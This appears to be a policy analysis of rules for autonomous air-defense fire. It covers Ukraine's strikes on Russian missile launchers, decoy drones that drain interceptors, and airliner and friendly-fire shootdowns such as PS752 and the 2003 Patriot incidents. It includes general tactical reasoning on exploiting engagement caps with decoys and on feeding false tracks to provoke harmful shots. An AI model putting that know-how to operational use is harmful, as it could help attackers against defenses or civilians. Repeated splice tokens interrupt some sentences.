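Ukraine began hunting Russia's ballistic missile launchers because it had few Patriot interceptors and no other reliable defense against ballistic missiles. President Zelensky announced the first hit on an Iskander launcher on August 22, 2026, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's hunt for Russia's ballistic missile launchers* (2026). Three months later the defense minister, Yevhenii Khmara, said Ukraine had hit 16 Iskander and S-400 launchers, according to Факти ICTV's *ЗСУ уразили 16 установок Іскандер і С-400 ворога за кілька місяців* (2026). He also said Russia had fired 153 ballistic missiles in October and was building one every five hours.

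A hit doesn't always destroy a launcher, either. Ukraine struck three launchers on the night of November 20, while Russia was firing 110 missiles, but Zelensky could confirm the destruction of only one (Kyiv Independent, *Ukrainian forces strike 3 Russian ballistic missile launchers, air defense gun-missile system*). Russia has also begun using longer-range Iskanders, which will make the launchers harder to hunt (Altman and Rogoway, 2026, *Russia Is Now Using Longer-Range Iskander Ballistic Missiles*).

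These campaigns are evidence for attacking launchers as well as intercepting missiles, but they are weak evidence for letting machines approve the attacks. Anatolii Khrapchynskyi, a former Ukrainian air force officer, told the Kyiv Independent that Ukraine lacked precise real-time coordinates and weapons fast enough to hit a launcher while it was exposed. Ukraine also needed American permission to fire ATACMS into Russia. Letting machines approve strikes would not solve any of these problems.

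### When one radar serves both jobs

A shell in flight follows a curve set mostly by gravity and air resistance. If a radar tracks part of the curve, a computer can extend it forward to where the shell will land and backward to the gun that fired it. An air-defense crew uses the predicted landing point to decide whether to intercept, and an artillery crew can use the gun's estimated position as a target. The backward estimate is less reliable for missiles that change course.

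Some systems that protect tanks do the same over a much shorter distance. Israel's Trophy, which destroys incoming rockets, can also show the crew where a rocket came from. An engineer could connect that information to the tank's gun so that it turned toward the shooter automatically. The gunner would then only have to fire, and might not notice a family in the shooter's building.

Ukraine's launcher hunt depends on shared data of this kind. A member of its special forces told the Kyiv Independent that NATO countries' early-warning radars are key to locating Iskanders when they fire. The same data lets the authorities sound air-raid alerts. Here, people still connect the warning to the strike, and a pilot needs live video to steer a drone onto a launcher.

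Some weapons can also be used for both interception and attack. UNN reports that the Ukrainian Air Force listed the S-400, a Russian air-defense system, among the possible sources of the ballistic missiles that Russia fired at Ukraine on November 26, 2026. The Ukrainian company Fire Point is adding a heat-seeking sensor to its FP-7 ground-attack missile to make an interceptor, according to The Maritime Executive's *War with Iran Has Left Western World Exposed to Ballistic Missiles*. A rule that exempted "air-defense missiles" from a cap would therefore exempt some attacks on cities. The sample rule avoids this problem because it depends on what the weapon is fired at. But a rival that sees an S-400 missile launched may not know for some seconds whether it is heading for an aircraft or a town.

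### Missile defense in US doctrine

American doctrine has long treated attacks on launchers as part of the same mission as interception. FAS's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2007) summarizes the doctrine that the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued that year, in which "offensive counterair" destroys aircraft and missiles before the enemy can use them and "defensive counterair" intercepts them once they are in use. The U.S. Air Force's *Counterair* describes a single mission to neutralize or destroy aircraft and missiles "before, during, and after launch". According to its summary of changes, the Joint Chiefs' *Joint Publication 3-01* (2017) also covers global strike as a way to counter air and missile threats.

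An exemption for "air and missile defense" could thus cover bombing a missile depot, if lawyers used this doctrine's definition of the phrase. The doctrine separates offensive from defensive counterair, so drafters could exempt only the defensive kind. The US Army has traditionally divided the work in a similar way, with air-defense units intercepting missiles while artillery, aviation and special forces attack launch sites.

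Lieutenant General John Rafferty, who heads the Army's Space and Missile Defense Command, wants to coordinate interception and counterattack more closely and use shared data to engage targets faster. In August 2026 he proposed "integrated offensive and defensive fires", which he also described as "defeating the arrow and killing the archer", according to Defense Daily's *Army Needs Comprehensive Missile Defeat Strategy, Rafferty Says* (2026). He called the strategy conceptual and said it was not yet in doctrine, though he thought the Army's tactics had always contained the idea. He did not call for automatic strikes in these remarks.

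The words "to intercept" in the main exemption from Directive 3000.09 are hard to read as covering a strike on a launcher. But the Department of Defense left them out of the exemption for defending uncrewed craft, so on a literal reading, a drone boat's supervised weapon could fire back at a launcher on shore without senior review. War on the Rocks points out that the directive does not prohibit any type of autonomous weapon, so the Pentagon could approve automatic return fire even without an exemption.

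### Would a line at the launcher hold?

Clause 4 of the sample rule requires a person to approve every strike on a launcher, operator or radar. The clause is easiest to justify when both sides have automatic return fire, because each reply is another launch for the other side to trace and answer. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine and Russia now hunt each other’s missile crews* (2025) describes people on both sides already tracing launches and firing back. If machines did this, each exchange could take only as long as the missiles' flight.

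A pause for approval, which an automatic system would not allow, can stop that cycle. In June 2019, Iran shot down an American Global Hawk drone, and President Trump ordered a retaliatory strike. He canceled it less than an hour before it was due, and the United States launched cyberattacks on Iranian radars and missile batteries instead, as The Forge recounts.

Suppose a defender's network detects a missile launch from land the attacker occupies. The launcher is on the defender's side of the legal border, so clause 3, which bans automatic fire across borders, does not apply. Within 30 seconds the network estimates the impact point and the launch point. A battery fires at the missile automatically, as clause 1 permits. The network also sends an armed drone toward the launcher, 10 kilometers away.

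If the launcher's crew needs five minutes to leave, the drone can get there in time. Flying at 180 kilometers an hour, it arrives in three minutes and 20 seconds, and an officer can study the site and watch the video on the way. Clause 4 therefore hardly hinders the defender here, because moving a drone and looking through its camera are not strikes. With a ballistic missile that cannot be recalled, the officer must approve the strike before launch. If the missile takes three minutes to arrive, she has about 90 seconds to decide. If the launcher is farther away, it will have left before the missile arrives, even if she approves at once.

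So the clause can work with a shared network only if its wording is tighter. An officer might approve strikes on "any launcher that fires tonight" at the start of her shift, which would leave the choice of targets to the network. The clause should require her to approve a strike only after the network has located the particular launcher.

A self-defense exemption also needs a rule for missiles that have only just left the ground. A weapon that destroys a missile 20 meters above its launcher will probably kill the launch crew too, and the weapon's owner could call that an interception. Drafters could treat any engagement within a set distance of a launcher as a strike on the launcher.

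Hurried approval is harder to prevent. The Forge, citing an investigation by Yuval Abraham of +972 Magazine, reports that the Israeli military used an AI system called Lavender to select people as targets in Gaza. Officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a strike, although the system was wrong in as many as 10 percent of cases. Lavender was not used to return fire, but officers who checked launchers that quickly would meet the wording of clause 4 but not its purpose.

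A shared network also makes the clause easier to undo. Before such networks, people in an air-defense unit had to call an artillery unit and ask it to fire on a launcher. If the network already holds the launcher's coordinates and can send them to a strike weapon, a commander under pressure may be able to remove the approval step by changing a setting.

### Tests of the approval step

Inspectors could play recordings of real launches through the network while no officer is logged in. The batteries should respond as usual, and the strike weapons should stay idle. Inspectors would need to repeat the test after every software update. They would also need to run it with communications cut, since a drone that loses contact should not attack a launcher on its own.

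They should test the officers too. They could add false launch points during an exercise, such as a school bus depot or a spot the launcher had already left, and count how many of those strikes the officers refused. If the officers approved nearly all of them, requiring a longer minimum review time or a fresh image might help. Records of real strikes should show when the network located the launcher, who approved the attack, and what that person could see.

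A rival is unlikely to get access to any of this, but it can measure how soon return fire arrives. Fast return fire doesn't prove that a machine approved it. Former Ukrainian defense minister Mykhailo Fedorov wants Ukraine's own ballistic missiles to kill Russian launch crews within a few minutes after those crews fire, and an officer could still approve such a strike. But if locating a launcher takes 30 seconds and a missile takes three minutes to reach it, and return fire keeps landing after three and a half minutes, nobody has had time to approve each strike.

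## Decoys and feints that draw defensive fire

An attacker can exploit a defense that is allowed to fire without limit, even if the defender uses that freedom in good faith. It can send cheap decoys so that the defense wastes interceptors and has fewer left for real weapons. Russia has used decoys this way on a large scale since 2024. An attacker can also try to make the defense hit something that causes deaths or an international crisis.

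### Russia's decoys

Most of the drones Russia sends deep into Ukraine are Shaheds, Iranian-designed attack drones. In August 2024, Russia began sending two kinds of decoy with them, the Gerbera and the Parody. The Parody is a crude wooden drone, according to Euromaidan Press' *Why Russian Shahed explosive drones increasingly evade Ukrainian air defenses* (2025). A Gerbera costs $2,000 to $3,000 and a Shahed $50,000 to $70,000, according to Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month* (2026). The same article reports that Russia planned to build about 50,000 decoys in 2026 alongside 60,000 attack drones.

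About 40 percent of the drones Russia launched in the last quarter of 2025 were decoys, according to calculations from official figures in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026). The share was usually higher in mass raids and could fall to 20 percent in small, targeted ones. Frontliner puts the share at 35 to 40 percent for large raids in mid-2026.

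The share of decoys may have fallen since. Ukraine's air force spokesman, Yurii Ihnat, counted more than 8,700 drones in October 2026, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russia adapts decoy drone for one-way attacks*. The General Staff counted 6,473 Shaheds that month, according to UA.News' *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026). If the two counts are comparable, only about a quarter of the drones were other types, and not all of those were decoys.

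Decoys work because a radar operator can't tell them from Shaheds. Ihnat told the Associated Press that a drone in flight is "just a point on the radar" with a speed, direction and altitude (Ukrinform, *AP: Russians start using thermobaric drones alongside decoys*). The air force therefore has to jam or shoot at all of them.

Even a crew that could recognize a Gerbera might not want to ignore it. Some decoys carry small explosive charges. Russia has also used Gerberas to gather electronic intelligence and carry smaller attack drones, according to UNITED24 Media's *Gerbera Drone Was a Decoy*. Ukraine's military intelligence agency says a larger version, the Gerbera-2, has a 25-kilogram warhead and a range of 1,200 kilometers. The agency also says a Gerbera-2 turned up on Poland's coast in September 2026.

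Decoys also make interception rates look better than they are. In the record raid of May 2026, Ukraine's defenses stopped 95 percent of 1,428 drones. If 40 percent of the 1,428 were decoys, and every drone that got through was an attack drone, the defenses stopped 92 percent of the attack drones. Nobody outside the military can check the actual rate, because the nightly reports count decoys and attack drones together, as in UNN's *Russia attacked Ukraine with a missile; 144 of 163 drones neutralized* (2026).

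It's also unclear how much the decoys help. On the night of December 5, 2025, Russia launched 653 drones, more than half of them decoys, and 60 hit something. That is 20 percent of the attack drones, compared with 29 percent for the whole month. On December 22, the share was 10 percent. So a smaller share of attack drones got through in the biggest raids, which had the most decoys. Anokhin thinks the drones in these raids are mainly meant to exhaust the defenses so that more of the expensive missiles get through, which a count of drone hits doesn't measure. He also finds that drones hit more often near the front line and the border, where their flights are shorter, so the comparison partly reflects where Russia was aiming.

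### What the defender spends

Published prices for one Patriot interceptor range from just over $3 million (Just Security, *How Ukraine Became a Drone Superpower*, 2026) to more than $5 million (The War Zone, *Inside Ukraine’s Interceptor Drone Innovations Swatting Down Thousands Of Russian Shaheds*). At $4 million, an interceptor fired at a $2,500 decoy costs 1,600 times as much as its target.

Supply is a bigger problem than price. Lockheed Martin delivered 620 PAC-3 MSEs, the newest Patriot interceptor, in 2025, according to Defense and Munitions. Ukraine alone used about 700 PAC-3s in four months of the following winter, according to Just Security. In July 2026 the US government raised the value of its multiyear order for the missile to as much as $58.62 billion. Lockheed Martin (2026) expects to triple its production capacity by the end of 2030.

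Russia fired more than 100 ballistic missiles in some months of 2026, which is enough to explain the shortage, so this evidence doesn't show that crews wasted Patriots on decoys. Frontliner reports that Ukrainian crews had also learned to use one PAC-3 per target instead of two or three.

Ukraine increasingly uses drones to shoot down other drones. A Sting interceptor costs about $2,500, roughly the same as a Gerbera. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) puts the success rate of interceptor drones at over 60 percent. If that means six kills for every ten drones launched, each kill uses about $4,200 worth of Stings. Ukraine still spends more to shoot down a Gerbera than Russia spends on the Gerbera, but the difference is now less than $2,000. When the target is a Shahed, Ukraine spends far less than Russia.

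Interceptor drones are also plentiful; Ukraine made 100,000 in 2025. Front-line units received more than 1,500 a day in December 2025 and January 2026, according to Air Force Times' *Novel interceptor drones bend air defense economics in Ukraine’s favor* (2026), while Russia launched an average of 166 long-range drones a day in December. That is about nine interceptors for every long-range drone, though many were presumably meant for other drones at the front. Defense is therefore more likely to be limited by pilots, radars and positioning than by the number of interceptors.

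### The Bekaa Valley in 1982

Drones can also make a defense reveal its position. On June 9, 1982, Israel attacked Syrian surface-to-air missile batteries in Lebanon's Bekaa Valley. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Bekaa Valley War* (2002), Israel sent drones first so that the Syrians would turn on their radars. Israeli jets then destroyed the batteries with missiles that home in on radar signals.

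The magazine says Israel destroyed all 19 batteries within two hours without losing an aircraft. The Jerusalem Post's *Operation Mole Cricket 19* (2016) puts the number at 15 of 19 and notes that the details remain classified. The drones were only part of the reason for Israel's success, because it had also tracked the batteries for some time and knew where they were that morning.

When the attack began, Syria ordered its own fighters to land. David Ivry, who commanded the Israeli Air Force, thought the Syrian commanders believed this would give them a "free-fire zone" in which they could shoot at anything that flew. Their crews had about as much freedom to fire as an exemption could give, but it didn't protect them. A cap on engagements wouldn't have protected them either, because a battery whose radar is on can be found before it fires. The magazine describes Syrian radars coming on, but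 not Syrian missiles being fired at the drones.

The same risk exists in Ukraine. Russia fits some of its drones with reconnaissance equipment, according to Militarnyi's *OSINT* (2026). A decoy that records radar signals as it approaches could help a later attack even if a cheap interceptor shoots it down.

### Provoking a harmful shot

Russia's decoys and Israel's drones were meant to exhaust defenses or expose them. An attacker that wanted a crisis would need the defense to hit something other than a decoy or drone. In theory, it could feed a false track into a defender's network so that a battery fired across a border at a nonexistent aircraft. It could also try to make a crew mistake a civilian aircraft for part of a raid, then blame the defender for the deaths.

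These scenarios are hypothetical but plausible, because crews have shot down airliners and friendly aircraft even when nobody was trying to fool them. A real case would be hard to prove. A government that had shot down an airliner would have an incentive to say it had been tricked, and its enemy would deny it. Investigators would need the original radar data to tell deception from an ordinary mistake.

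A cap on engagements does almost nothing here, because a system allowed ten can fire across a border with the first, and an alert set at twenty wouldn't go off. Clause 2 of the sample rule would help by allowing automatic fire only at uncrewed targets, and clause 3 would help by banning it across borders. But both depend on the track being right. If false data puts an aircraft on the wrong side of the border, the system will treat a shot that breaks clause 3 as permitted.

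It might therefore make sense to require approval for the first shot when no raid is under way, at least against slow targets. If a lone drone approaches on a quiet night, someone usually has time to check it with a second sensor. Stopping to make the same check is riskier once a raid has clearly begun.

Shooting down a decoy can also do harm even when nobody has made a mistake. On the night of November 11, 2026, wreckage from targets that Ukraine had shot down fell in seven places. If a decoy carries no explosives, the interceptor and the debris may be the only danger to people below.

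### How decoys exploit each rule

Suppose a defense has 120 interceptors, and each has a 90 percent chance of destroying its target. On each of three nights, the enemy sends 60 attack drones mixed with 40 decoys. The defense can't tell them apart, fires once at each, and gets no new interceptors. The table shows how many attack drones get through on average.

| Rule | First night | Second night | Third night | Total |
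|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 6 | 49 | 60 | 115 |
| Cap of 50 engagements a night, never renewed | 33 | 33 | 49 | 115 |

The totals are the same because both defenses eventually fire all 120 interceptors, 40 percent of them at decoys. Without the decoys, 72 attack drones would get through under either rule. Over three nights, then, the decoys do equal damage to both defenses, and the cap affects only its timing.

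If the defense restocks after the first night, the cap has let 27 extra attack drones through to save interceptors the defense did not need. The capped defense does better only if it later uses the saved interceptors on something more dangerous, such as ballistic missiles. But a commander who expects ballistic missiles can hold some interceptors back without a cap.

A hard cap is also quicker to exploit. On the first night, adding 40 decoys raises the number of attack drones that get through from 15 to 33 under the cap. With no cap, the number stays at six because the defense has enough interceptors for everything. Under an exemption, decoys help the attacker only once they empty the magazine, but under a cap they help as soon as they use up the allowance, which will normally be smaller.

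Keeping the cap secret would help only for a while, because an enemy that raids the same defenses for months learns a lot about them. Withington, of the Royal United Services Institute, said that the secrets of Russia's air defenses are "by and large" known after years of fighting, according to La Nación's *Russia fends off swarms of Ukrainian drones a day*. The cap would be one of the easier secrets to work out, because the battery would always stop firing at the same number.

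If an operator has to approve every shot and spends 15 seconds on each decoy, 40 decoys take ten minutes. This delays decisions about the real drones and makes the operator more likely to start approving everything.

An alert threshold fails differently, because officers will probably stop responding if the alert goes off every night. If it is set at 20 intercepts, twelve attack drones and eight decoys are enough to trigger it. Frontliner reports that few Ukrainian civilians now react to air raid alerts for Shaheds. Officers may do better because they are trained and paid to respond, but most of these civilians ignore the alerts even though their own lives are at stake. A higher threshold would trigger fewer alerts, but on most nights nothing would prompt officers to look.

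Still, the defense keeps firing when officers ignore an alert, so decoys are a good argument against a hard cap during a raid but a weaker one against the sample rule. In a long war, though, they might make the rule's fifth clause worthless.

### How defenders respond

Cheap interceptors reduce the need to identify decoys. If interceptors are not scarce, a shot is worth taking when the damage it is expected to prevent exceeds its cost. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that a target is an attack drone, and a Sting interceptor has a 60 percent chance of hitting it. A $2,500 Sting is worth using if an attack drone would do more than about $7,000 of damage, which nearly any hit on a building would. A $4 million Patriot with a 90 percent chance of hitting is worth using only if an attack drone would do more than $7 million of damage, and the threshold is higher still if the Patriot might be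 needed later against ballistic missiles.

Interceptor drones also keep people involved. A pilot who steers one by its camera may see the target before hitting it, and could break off or switch to another target. Just Security describes a two-person Ukrainian crew that shot down 23 Shaheds with Sting interceptors in one engagement in March 2026. In February, interceptor drones accounted for 70 percent of the Shaheds shot down in the Kyiv region.

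Faster drones have since weakened this defense. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that Russia launched about 350 jet-powered drones in June 2026 and 1,500 in July. Ihnat counted more than 4,000 in October. Ukraine stopped 66 percent of the jets that month, compared with 89 percent of ordinary Shaheds. The Gerbera-2 has a rear-facing camera for spotting interceptors. Unless its new interceptor drones can catch the jets, Ukraine may have to use missiles against them, which would make wasting a shot on a decoy expensive again.

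Sorting targets helps when they differ greatly. Radar can separate a jet flying at 500 kilometers an hour from a propeller drone, and microphones might in principle pick out a smaller engine. But a decoy can be built to copy a Shahed's speed and radar signature so that defenders can't tell the two apart. Some Gerberas also carry warheads, which makes identifying one correctly less useful.

Defenders can also let some objects pass, decoys or not, as Israel does with missiles headed for open areas. This is harder with drones, which can turn toward a city after defenders have decided to ignore them, so crews would have to keep tracking them and be ready to fire. Jamming is another way to avoid firing an interceptor at every target, though better antennas have made Russian drones more resistant to it.

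### Measuring which rule decoys exploit most

The most useful figure would be how many more real weapons get through for each decoy launched. To calculate it, a military would need to examine wreckage and camera footage after a raid and label as many targets as possible as decoys or real weapons. It would also need to know what the defense fired at each target and how many interceptors remained.

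Analysts could then replay the raid with and without the decoys, under a hard cap, an approval requirement and an exemption in turn. The replay would have to cover several weeks of raids and include actual interceptor deliveries, because a single night makes an exemption look better than it is. Analysts should count the interceptors fired at decoys separately by type, since losing a hundred Stings may matter less than losing one PAC-3.

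To learn whether officers would respond to an alert, which a replay can't show, the military could record how long they took to look at the screen after each alert and whether that time grew over months of raids. It could also insert an obvious error into an exercise, such as an airliner labeled as a drone, and see whether anyone caught it as often after the twentieth alert as after the first.

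## Airliners and friendly aircraft shot down by air defenses

Between 1988 and 2024, air defenses shot down at least five airliners, killing 880 people. Militaries have also shot down their own side's aircraft, most recently in the war with Iran. An exemption that lets a system fire without human approval might lead to more such mistakes. But a person made the decision to fire in most of these cases, so requiring human approval would not necessarily have prevented them.

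### Five airliners

The table draws on the US Navy's investigation of the first shootdown, the Interstate Aviation Committee's investigation of the second, Dutch investigators and a Dutch court for the third, and Iran's accident investigators for the fourth. For the fifth, it relies mainly on what Russian president Vladimir Putin said in October 2025. The last two accounts are less trustworthy because Iran was investigating its own armed forces and Putin was speaking for the side that fired.

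| Flight | Alert state | Time to decide | What went wrong | Who decided | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, July 1988 | USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats | Under four minutes | The crew took a climbing airliner for an attacking fighter | The ship's captain | 290 |
| Siberia Airlines 1812, October 2001 | Ukrainian exercise in peacetime | No enemy deadline | A missile meant for a practice drone hit the airliner | A crew fired at the drone | 78 |
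| Malaysia Airlines MH17, July 2014 | War in eastern Ukraine | Unknown | The crew probably took it for a military aircraft | The crew of a Buk missile launcher | 298 |
| Ukraine International PS752, January 2020 | Iran expected an American attack | Ten seconds, according to an Iranian general | A misaligned system showed the airliner in the wrong direction | An operator, without the required approval | 176 |
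| Azerbaijan Airlines 8243, December 2024 | Ukrainian drone raid near Grozny | Unknown | Missiles fired at drones exploded beside the airliner, according to Putin | Unknown | 38 |

The Vincennes had the Aegis combat system, but its captain authorized the shot himself. Members of his crew told him the aircraft was descending toward the ship, although Aegis had recorded it climbing along a commercial route. The Navy's investigators blamed stress and the crew's expectation of an attack. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected the identification. That slightly overstates what Aegis did, because it supplied correct data, including a civilian transponder code, but the crew still had to identify the aircraft, and some of them believed they had seen a military code. An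 automatic mode set to fire only at anti-ship missiles would probably have ignored a climbing airliner.

Iran already had a rule requiring approval to fire when its forces shot down flight PS752, an airliner leaving Tehran. According to Iranian investigators, the crew had moved the missile system and failed to realign it, so the airliner appeared to be coming from a different direction. The operator took it for a cruise missile, reported it, got no reply and fired without approval. An approval rule depends on working communications and on operators holding fire when nobody answers, even if they believe a missile is seconds from killing people.

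The crew that hit the Siberia Airlines flight never chose it as a target. Their missile, a long-range S-200, most likely lost the practice drone and homed in on the airliner far beyond it. Having a person approve the target does little to prevent this kind of accident. A missile may also have strayed from its target near Grozny. Soon after that crash, Putin apologized that the incident had happened in Russian airspace but did not say that Russia had fired. Ten months later he said that two Russian missiles had exploded about ten meters from the plane. His account does not make clear whether the crew mistook the airliner for a drone or the missiles went astray.

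### Patriot in 2003

Patriot batteries shot down two friendly jets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three people. The most detailed public account of the first shootdown is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). The Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait when the Patriot system classified it as a radar-homing (anti-radiation) missile heading for the battery. The battery's crew fired in self-defense, killing both airmen.

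Several things had gone wrong before that. The classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have, so a descending jet could fit them. The Tornado's friend-or-foe equipment had a fault that its crew didn't know about. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted friend-or-foe signal that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew relied on a radio relay through a neighboring battery and knew little about other air traffic. The planners had not accounted for the Patriot batteries' locations when they set the return route.

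The Ministry of Defence says the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, much longer than the ten seconds that Americans for Responsible Innovation cites. If the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A required delay might therefore have saved the airmen, even though requiring the crew's approval did not. But if the target had been a real anti-radiation missile, it might have killed the Patriot crew during that delay.

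US Central Command concluded that the crew that shot down the Tornado jet had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within its rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). A self-defense exemption would have covered that shot unless the exemption set a standard for how sure the crew had to be of the threat.

The second jet was a US Navy F/A-18, which Patriot classified as a ballistic missile. Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018) describes the shot as automatic. Officers who were worried about the supposed missile had the launchers brought to readiness while the system was in automatic mode, and it fired. Of the cases here, this is the clearest example of what people fear from an exemption.

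The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defense secretary, called Patriot's missile defense in that war a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none caused any damage. The board blamed the shootdowns partly on friend-or-foe equipment that had already performed poorly in exercises, and partly on air-defense systems that did not share information. It also faulted Patriot's largely automatic operation, with operators trained to trust the software. That approach would suit a heavy missile attack, but the war in Iraq involved about 41,000 coalition flights and only nine missiles.

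With so many friendly aircraft in the air, even a very reliable system will hit some. US Patriot units shot down two in 41,000 flights, or one in 20,500. Hawley (2007) points out in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that these units carried out only 11 engagements in the war, so friendly aircraft made up 18 percent of their targets. Both figures are correct, and supporters of automation could cite the first while opponents cite the second.

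Hawley traces the shootdowns to decisions made years earlier. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but its developers had not fully fixed the problem, and operator training did not warn of it. Crews practiced routines instead of judgment, and the Army put inexperienced people in key positions. The Army's own board of inquiry concluded that Patriot was too deadly for crews with so little training. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the officers who controlled Patriot fire had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of other aircraft had weakened.

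The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control. It also expected future wars to be harder than the Iraq war, with crews having to handle missiles and aircraft at the same time.

### Friendly fire since 2024

On December 22, 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Houthi forces in Yemen had attacked the cruiser's carrier group with drones and cruise missiles, and American jets were returning to the carrier. The Gettysburg's crew mistook one of them, which was set up as a refueling tanker, for an anti-ship cruise missile, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Both aviators survived. The ship also narrowly missed a second jet.

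The Navy's 152-page investigation of the shootdown found a quick series of missteps, as well as rushed training and failed equipment, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The Navy's summary, reproduced by Seawaves, also mentions a lack of integrated training. Navy officials repeatedly called the shootdown preventable despite the pressure of combat, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). These were mostly the same problems as in the 2003 Patriot shootdowns, although the system was different and crews had had twenty years to learn from Patriot.

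At the start of March 2026, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15Es, and all six crew members ejected safely. The Congressional Research Service lists all three as friendly-fire losses, according to Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026). US Central Command blamed Kuwaiti air defenses, which suggests missile batteries, but unnamed sources told The Wall Street Journal that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had fired three missiles, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026). An Iranian drone had just killed six American troops at a Kuwaiti port, and one source said the Kuwaitis were on edge. If the sources are right, a pilot decided to fire, and no limit on autonomous weapons would have applied.

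Central Command is investigating whether friendly fire caused the crash of an American F-16 in the Strait of Hormuz on December 4, 2026, according to Political Wire's *U.S. Military Is Investigating Friendly Fire in F-16 Downing* (2026), which cites The New York Times. The pilot survived. Iran's military claims that another American F-16 fired on the plane, according to The American Conservative's *Iran War Day 281*, but Iran has an obvious interest in embarrassing its enemy.

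### Experiments on trust in automated identification

Accident reports describe only the times when people and machines failed. Experiments can also count the times when a person caught the machine's mistake.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Each person saw ten pictures of partly hidden aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to say whether each aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

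People changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those with somewhat more, and 16 percent for those with the most. People also switched more often when they read that the adviser had been tested extensively.

These participants were poor stand-ins for a trained crew. In five practice rounds, with no time limit and nothing hidden, they averaged 2.65 correct answers, barely better than the 2.5 expected from guessing, so they had good reason to take advice.

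Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 young people from the earlier study who had attended university. The cadets got 77 percent of the practice rounds right. They switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9 percent for the civilians. In rounds where the AI was wrong, the rates estimated with a statistical model were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians. Training may help, but the cadets differed from the civilians in other ways, and they took the test three years later, when AI was more familiar.

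The study also probably overstates how often people rejected correct advice. It reports a rate of about 45 percent for both groups, which would be alarming in air defense because each rejection could let a missile through. According to the paper, the rate covers only trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. But it is based on 516 cadet trials, and the 236 cadets would have received AI advice in only about 524 of the easier rounds altogether. The count therefore seems to include people who kept their answer because the AI agreed with it.

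Neither experiment tested operator supervision. Participants faced no consequences for a wrong answer, and they gave their own answer before hearing the advice, whereas a Patriot operator sees the computer's label from the start. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more errors of this kind when automation is consistently accurate. This is worrying for air defense because a supervisor who has watched a system identify thousands of tracks correctly will find it hard to doubt its next identification.

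### What clause 2 would have changed

Clause 2 of the sample rule allows automatic fire only at uncrewed targets. It would not clearly have saved any of these aircraft.

Patriot classified both jets in 2003 as missiles. The Gettysburg's crew mistook another jet for a cruise missile, and the Iranian operator made the same mistake with PS752. A system that followed clause 2 would have treated all four aircraft as uncrewed if it had misidentified them in the same way. The Vincennes crew thought they saw a crewed fighter, so the clause would have required a person's approval, which the captain gave. The Buk crew that destroyed MH17 probably also thought they were firing at a crewed aircraft.

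A tighter exemption would allow automatic fire only at targets that move in ways no crewed aircraft can, such as a warhead falling at several times the speed of sound. The system would treat any other target as crewed until a second source, such as a camera or a radar that had tracked it since launch, indicated otherwise. This would protect airliners better, but operators would often have to approve shots at cruise missiles, which fly about as fast as airliners.

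In the sample rule's raid, eight cruise missiles crossed the border two minutes from the air base. One operator spending 15 seconds on each would need the whole two minutes, leaving no time for the last interceptors to reach their targets. Two operators would finish in one minute, which is probably manageable for a land battery with other sensors to consult. But a ship that detects a low-flying missile 20 seconds away can't wait for confirmation.

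Even the tighter version would not have protected the Navy jet shot down in 2003. Patriot had classified it as a ballistic missile, and a false track can show a speed that the aircraft never reached.

### Closing the airspace

A cap of ten engagements would not have prevented most of the airliner shootdowns, since each took only one or two. The possible exception is the shootdown near Grozny, which the cap would have prevented if the crew had already used all ten engagements on drones.

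Closing the airspace could have protected four of the five flights, which accounted for 590 of the 880 deaths. Ukraine had closed the airspace over its eastern war zone only up to 32,000 feet, and MH17 was flying at 33,000 feet when it was shot down. The Dutch Safety Board found that Ukraine had sufficient reason to close the airspace completely, and that 160 airliners crossed the area that day. Iran let PS752 take off a few hours after firing missiles at American bases in Iraq. Ukraine could have kept airliners farther from its missile exercise in 2001. Closing the airspace would have been harder in the case of Iran Air 655, because the gunboat battle began at short notice under a busy air route.

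Ukraine has kept its airspace closed to civilian flights since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. Its air defenses have since fired at tens of thousands of drones without shooting down an airliner over Ukraine.

Governments have to close airspace early, though. Russia's aviation authority said it had ordered aircraft out of the area around Grozny during the drone raid, but the Azerbaijani airliner was already there. Governments have reasons to delay. Closing airspace costs airlines and airports money and can alarm the public. It can also show an enemy that an attack is coming, so a government that plans to fire missiles at night may want the evening's departures to look normal.

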